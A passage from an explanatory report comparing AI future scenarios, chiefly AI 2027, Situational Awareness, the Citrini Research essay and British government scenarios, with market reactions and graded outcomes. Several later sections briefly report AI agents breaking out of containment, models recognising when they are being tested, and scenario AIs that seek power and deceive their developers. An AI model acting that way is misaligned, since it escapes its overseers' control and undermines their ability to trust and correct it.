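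Economists usually study such days with an event study, which estimates how a share normally moves with the market and subtracts that from its actual move. If a share normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market and the market falls 1 percent, the share should fall 1.2 percent, so a 6 percent fall leaves 4.8 percentage points to explain. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this method to AI news in early 2026 and finds the sharpest falls among companies whose revenue depends most directly on slow, expensive modernisation of old software. That fits the COBOL announcement better than the essay. But the study centres on 24 February and its main window includes the days before and after, so it can't separate the effects of the two. It also describes its results as exploratory.

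The best evidence for the essay's influence is the odd mixture of companies whose shares fell. A food delivery firm, credit card companies and private equity firms all appear in the essay but have little to do with COBOL, and tariffs don't explain why DoorDash fell at least six times as far as the S&P 500. However, journalists chose their examples after seeing the prices, and may have left out companies in the essay whose shares held their value. A fairer test would compare every company that Citrini Research named with a similar one that it didn't.

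The essay probably pushed down the shares of some companies it named. The case that it moved the whole market is much weaker. The Dow has only 30 members, including IBM, American Express and Visa, and gives more weight to those with high share prices. This helps explain why the Dow fell further than the S&P 500.

### What economists replied

Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight (summarised in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Flight noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. He also argued that replacing office workers would require far more computing power. Demand would push up its price until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks, and the replacement would stop there. The figures on jobs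 and use describe early 2026, so they are weak evidence about 2028, but the argument about the cost of computing is a real objection to a loop that Citrini Research describes as having "no natural brake".

Flight's main objection is that the money companies save doesn't disappear. In the essay's example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Workers lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to shareholders. If workers spent 90 percent of their pay, and the suppliers and shareholders spend or invest only 50 percent of what they gain, total spending falls by $12 million. If the suppliers and shareholders also spend or invest 90 percent, it doesn't fall. In the essay, technology companies also spend up to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, and that money pays workers and suppliers too.

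Krugman makes a similar argument and adds that AI would lower prices, leaving other consumers with more to spend. The only way he can see AI causing a recession is through debt. If the people and companies that lose out owe a lot, they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. Krugman finds no evidence of this, whereas mortgages and loans to software companies are central to Citrini Research's story. This makes the disagreement easier to investigate, because economists could find out how many months well-paid office workers could keep paying their mortgages after losing their jobs.

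Some commentators defended part of the scenario. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who coined the term, thinks that Britain and the United States have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. The precedent makes it more plausible that workers could gain little from AI for decades, but it gives less support to a collapse in demand, since Britain's economy kept growing then.

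### When a scenario changes what it describes

A scenario can also affect whether its own events happen, which social scientists call reflexivity. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because a rumour of failure leads its customers to withdraw their money. In Citrini Research's story, companies whose shares have fallen by half cut staff and buy AI to satisfy their boards. If the essay lowered real share prices, it slightly increased the pressure on companies to do the same, but a fall of a few percent in one day is far too small to start a self-fulfilling spiral. The essay may equally have made a crisis less likely, if lenders who read it checked how many of their loans depended on office workers' salaries.

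Critics of *AI 2027* worry about a more dangerous version of the same effect. According to the notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a podcast episode on US-China relations, one speaker charged that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* "hyperstition the race", meaning that they make it real by telling stories about it. *Situational Awareness* is a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, who urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Marcus and Ngo made related criticisms of the AI Futures Project's stories.

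A simple game with invented payoffs shows when the charge would be right. Each payoff is how much one country's leaders value an outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival races, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. Leaders should hold back if *p* is below 50 percent. A story that raises their estimate from 40 to 60 percent would therefore start a race, and the rival's leaders might read the same story.

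But *AI 2027* also describes how the winner of a race could lose control of its AI. If that convinces leaders that winning is worth 2 instead of 3, they should hold back until *p* reaches two thirds, so they would still hold back at 60 percent. Readers of the Chinese summaries that left out the dangerous AI, or of any summary that keeps only the rivalry, would see the reason to race but not this reason to hold back. The story makes no difference if leaders value winning above mutual restraint, at 5 for example, because they would race whatever they expected the rival to do.

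Vance's answer about a pause depended on this estimate of what China would do. But the scenario could only have strengthened the race with China, not started it, because the United States had begun restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, two and a half years before *AI 2027* was published.

The opposite argument is that a frightening story can prevent what it describes. In October 1983, President Reagan watched an early copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it had left him depressed. Four years later, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of missiles. The diary is unusually good evidence that the film affected him, but it doesn't show that the film led to the treaty, because the Soviet Union had a new leader by then and negotiators had been at work for years.

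Successful warnings are also difficult to score. Suppose forecasters correctly estimate that each of many possible disasters has a 30 percent chance of happening if nobody acts. Half of their warnings persuade a government to act, which lowers the chance of those disasters to 10 percent. Disasters will then follow about 20 percent of all the warnings, and the forecasters will wrongly look too pessimistic.

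Sarma and colleagues list reflexivity, the tendency of forecasts to affect what they predict, as an obstacle to validating AGI forecasts. They note that models of computing power and takeoff increasingly shape investment in AI. An investor who reads that AGI will arrive by 2030 may pay for a data centre that brings it closer, and the forecast then looks more accurate partly because people believed it. The RAND team wants forecasters to be independent of the organisations they make predictions about. That would stop companies from issuing bold forecasts to attract money, but investors can also act on independent forecasts.

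The team's advice to link forecasts to policy choices is more useful here. A forecaster could give a disaster a 30 percent chance if Congress passes no new law and a 10 percent chance if it does. If the law passes and no disaster follows, critics can judge the forecast by the 10 percent estimate rather than the 30 percent one. The 30 percent estimate would remain untested unless another country faced the same danger without such a law.

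## Comparing scenarios with what happened

Many AI scenarios made claims about dates that have now passed, and people have begun to grade those claims. The right standard depends on the type of scenario. A forecast of a company's revenue can be right or wrong, but the British government's five scenarios can't be wrong in the same way, because officials presented all of them as possibilities. A set like that can succeed by including something close to what happened, identifying signs to watch for, or helping departments make better decisions.

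*AI 2027* is somewhere in between, because it is one unlikely story full of dates and quantities that anyone can check.

### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first grades in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They gave each quantity a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

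OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out at the beginning of April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months. Dividing the scenario's time by the actual time gives a multiplier between 0.33 and 0.5, and the team's own figure was 0.44.

| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | Outcome | Pace |
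|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | On course | 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
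| How much AI speeds up software research | – | – | 0.17 |
| Computing power | – | Largest training run may not have grown | Mostly on pace |

The score for task length depends on which prediction progress is compared with. The team originally published a graph with an error in it, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed. The higher score is better for judging the team's model, and the lower one for judging the forecast that readers saw.

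The team found that overall progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, but that figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 quantities concerned computing power, so the team averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. As a hypothetical example, if all seven predictions about computing power were exactly on pace and the other eight, in three categories, were at half pace, the average would be 73 percent across the 15 predictions but 62.5 percent across the four categories.

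The team argued that computing power deserved less weight because there is more uncertainty about how capable AI will be with a given amount of it. This is reasonable, and the change lowered their own grade, so they didn't make it to look more accurate. But they still chose the predictions, outcomes and method used in the grading.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both expected a score below 100 percent. In the story, AGI arrives around the middle of 2027, about 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median at the time was about a year later, or 39 months after publication. That implied a steady pace of 27/39, or about 70 percent of the story's pace. Lifland's median of 2031 implied a pace below 40 percent, so by this measure 2025 went considerably faster than he expected.

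### The disputed speed-up score

The lowest score, 17 percent, was for how much AI speeds up software research. A critic on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that the overall grade mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. The estimate for early 2025 was too high because the team wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI.

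Suppose a team believes AI already makes research 1.1 times as fast and predicts that this will rise to 1.3 by the end of the year (the numbers here are invented). It later learns that the starting figure should have been 1.0 and that the year-end figure was 1.14. Measured from the mistaken 1.1, the speed-up grew by 0.04 instead of 0.2, or 20 percent of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected 1.0, it grew by 0.14, or 70 percent of the predicted pace.

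Lifland gave a different explanation on the same page, saying that progress had been 17 percent slower than predicted. That would be a score of 83 percent, which doesn't fit Kokotajlo's reply. Until the team settles what the number means, it is weak evidence for either side.

### What changed during 2026

In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used 75 percent for a new forecast. The new estimate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the team had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly wrong one for SWE-bench Verified, and some old predictions about computing power. Some of the improvement was probably real, because Kokotajlo and colleagues had already reported in April that AI agents were improving at coding faster than they had expected.

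The team also graded predictions that it couldn't reduce to a number. As predicted, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants in 2025, few people used them, and specialised coding agents did much better. Some of the other correct predictions were easy to make. The team admits that its description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already accurate when it was published.

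AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about 2025 in the size of the leading company's lead. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team judged the real lead to be two months at most. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the team had seen no sign of either. The story was closer on the gap between Chinese and American models, which it put at six months and which was actually about seven.

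AI's speedup of software research had the lowest score in February, but by November it was ahead of the story, if Lifland and colleagues were right that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their figure applies to all progress, including the part that comes from having more chips. If half of progress normally comes from software, software research has to be 2.4 times as fast to produce that, since the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7. In the story, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

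This reversal shows the weakness of using one multiplier to predict later dates. Dividing the remaining time by 0.65 assumes that progress will continue at 65% of the predicted pace. If AI speeds up its own development, a small error about when that speedup starts can make the scenario look too fast one year and too slow the next.

### How other people graded it

*AI 2027* did better in an outside check from the autumn of 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put reality about one month behind the scenario and counted every prediction for August as essentially fulfilled by the end of September. Only about four months had passed between publication and August, so a one-month delay means that four months' progress took five months. That is a pace of 80 percent, which is closer to 65 percent than a one-month delay suggests. The check was also generous, because the best score on SWE-bench Verified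 hadn't reached the predicted 85 percent by the end of the year.

In the harshest recent assessment, Naam calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The scenario's chart had AI by now completing tasks that take months. In data from inside the companies, AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks.

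Naam's comparison is a useful warning against reading that chart as a description of office work. It tests the prediction less directly, because the authors were projecting task lengths as METR measures them and had said that real work could be much harder. A 100-fold gap is also fewer than seven doublings, which would take about two years if the length of real tasks AI can complete grew as quickly as it does on METR's tasks. Naam argues that it is growing much more slowly. He and the authors therefore mostly disagree about which measurements matter for automating research, and a better formula for the multiplier wouldn't settle that.

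### *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo's 2021 story covers five years, so it has been tested over a longer period than *AI 2027*. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had placed US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI matching people at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The story's wave of AI propaganda didn't arrive, and Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that such propaganda was less effective than feared.

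Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and was introducing it to readers, so this is a friendly assessment. Even so, Kokotajlo published the story more than a year before ChatGPT, and its main sequence, popular chatbots followed by useful assistants, described the following years well. The two dating errors both placed events too late, whereas most of the errors in *AI 2027* for 2025 placed them too early. Kokotajlo therefore doesn't seem to have a constant bias towards fast progress that a reader could correct for.

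A more serious problem is that people remember the story because it did well. Several people wrote stories at the 2021 workshop, and nobody has published grades for the rest. If 20 people each had a 10 percent chance of writing a mostly accurate story by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88 percent. *AI 2027* is better evidence of skill in this respect, because Kokotajlo was already known for the first story and thousands of people were waiting to check the second.

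### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's essays of June 2024 made predictions about both technology and politics.

| Claim | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow about threefold a year | Roughly right in the first year |
| Spending on data centres rises towards a trillion dollars | Faster than predicted |
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track in benchmarks |
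| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Behind |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms give the United States a lasting lead | Mostly wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Undecided |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Undecided |

Second Thoughts put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at about $60 billion a year in the spring of 2026, so the revenue prediction was wrong by less than a factor of two.

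The mistaken prediction about open models matters more because much of Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on it. American companies keep their advantage if they lock up their algorithms and model weights and China has nothing comparable. But by mid-2026, Chinese companies were releasing open models only about three to six months behind the best American ones. With a gap that small, secrecy could delay a rival by months but not deny it the technology. Aschenbrenner could correctly reply that the best models are still closed. A few months might also be decisive if AI were rapidly improving itself, but that claim is still untested.

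### The AI Digest survey

Scenario authors may do well simply because everyone who follows AI closely makes similar predictions. We can compare scenario authors with other forecasters using a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, in which 421 people predicted at the start of 2025 where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI published the results in an analysis written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

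| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
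| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Both *AI 2027* and the survey's forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but *AI 2027* expected a similar score about six months sooner. *AI 2027* was much more accurate on revenue. It predicted $18 billion for the leading company alone, more than the survey's median for three companies. It was published a few months later, when more information was available, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The survey also started from an outdated revenue figure. The true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion.

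Both groups expected the public to worry more than it did. In August, the AI Futures Project said its biggest error was on its measure of public attention, though it wondered whether the measure was a bad one. Together with the absence of the predicted propaganda and China's slower reaction, this suggests that scenarios are less reliable about how societies will respond than about what AI will be able to do.

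The survey is weak evidence on whether scenario authors forecast better than sceptics, because few sceptics took part. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would go extremely badly. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because they interpret the scores differently.

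The RE-Bench result also tests the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. In the fastest one, the score rises by no more than 0.25 a year, from 0.75 in 2024 to about 1.0 in 2025. The actual score was higher, although it came from only five of the seven tasks. Even an illustrative range should have included the first year's result if it was meant to span slow and fast progress.

At least one forecast for 2026 seems to have erred in the same direction. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reported that their mid-January prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious by early March.

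### What the British scenarios of 2023 left out

The British scenarios describe 2030, so nobody can yet say which comes closest, but events in 2026 show a gap in the set. The Government Office for Science gave every scenario either the lowest or the highest possible score for access to AI. Access in 2026 belongs in the middle of that scale, because a few companies control the best models but anyone can download models that are some months behind.

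The set also links low safety with open access. The two scenarios with low safety scores both have the highest access score, while the three in which a few companies control AI all score 4 or 5 for safety. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's, and OpenAI keeps its best models closed. An official who used the set to decide where to look for accidents would have concentrated on open models. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge is a partial exception because, according to its summary, nobody may be able to evaluate such a capable system for every use. The 2026 set fills this gap with Take-Off, which scores low on both access and safety.

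Some developments appear in none of the five summaries:

- **Famous theorems.** An Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Zvi reports in *AI #196*.
- **Cryptography.** AI found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, the US government and eight technology companies are urging a rapid move to methods designed to resist quantum computers.
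- **AI research.** No summary describes AI speeding up its own development, although the top of the capability scale included systems that improve themselves.

British officials expected scientific breakthroughs and more cyberattacks in general, so the first two weren't completely outside what they imagined. But a department that tested its plans for storing secret records against the five summaries would have found no reason to replace its encryption early.

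One scenario, AI Disappoints, has already become hard to believe. It has the lowest AI capability score, which in the 2023 set meant systems that only respond to requests under human oversight. AI agents passed that level long before 2030. The scenario was a reasonable choice in 2023, when a slowdown was plausible, but departments should no longer test policies against it. The 2026 set avoids this problem by redefining the scale.

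The 2023 report also contained a few ordinary forecasts, which did well. Officials expected a few large companies to dominate the most advanced AI over the following years. They were also right to warn that more general systems would be harder to evaluate. By 2026, evaluators had to deal with models that often recognised when someone was testing them.

### Accurate early steps and untested later ones

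Most of the alarming events in *AI 2027* happen in 2027 or later. The critic on Second Thoughts argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a slower, more complicated process make similar predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland disagreed and expected that anyone who looked carefully would find plenty of evidence before then.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how both could be partly right. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to a rapid takeoff driven by automated research. If useful coding agents in 2025 were 80 percent likely with a takeoff coming and 60 percent likely otherwise, seeing them should raise the estimate only to 25 percent. A doubling of the pace of AI research by late 2026 would be stronger evidence. If that was 30 percent likely with a takeoff coming and 5 percent likely otherwise, seeing it should raise the estimate from 25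 to 67 percent.

The second step depends on what caused the doubling. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If this made a doubling 20 percent likely even without a coming takeoff, the estimate would rise only to 33 percent. METR was confident that training compute wasn't the cause, but companies also spend money on experiments and staff. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complained that too much was missing from METR's report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most worried, also called for far more and better evidence.

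Even a confirmed takeoff would not test the story's ending, which depends on Agent-4's goals. Lifland said on AXRP that, in the story, the AI comes to value power and other things useful for almost any purpose for their own sake. A correct forecast of OpenAI's revenue does not show whether that will happen. Breakouts by AI agents are more relevant because they show that developers can fail to contain their systems, but an agent can break out to finish a task without having any long-term goals of its own.

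The early errors may be more useful than the early successes for judging the later steps. If the leading companies are still within two months of each other when one of them discovers that its AI is deceiving it, that company will have much less time to investigate than OpenBrain has. Its rivals' AI systems may also have the same problem. Veld's scenario, in which several such systems bargain with one another, starts from a gap of one month and so fits the race of 2026 better than the original does.
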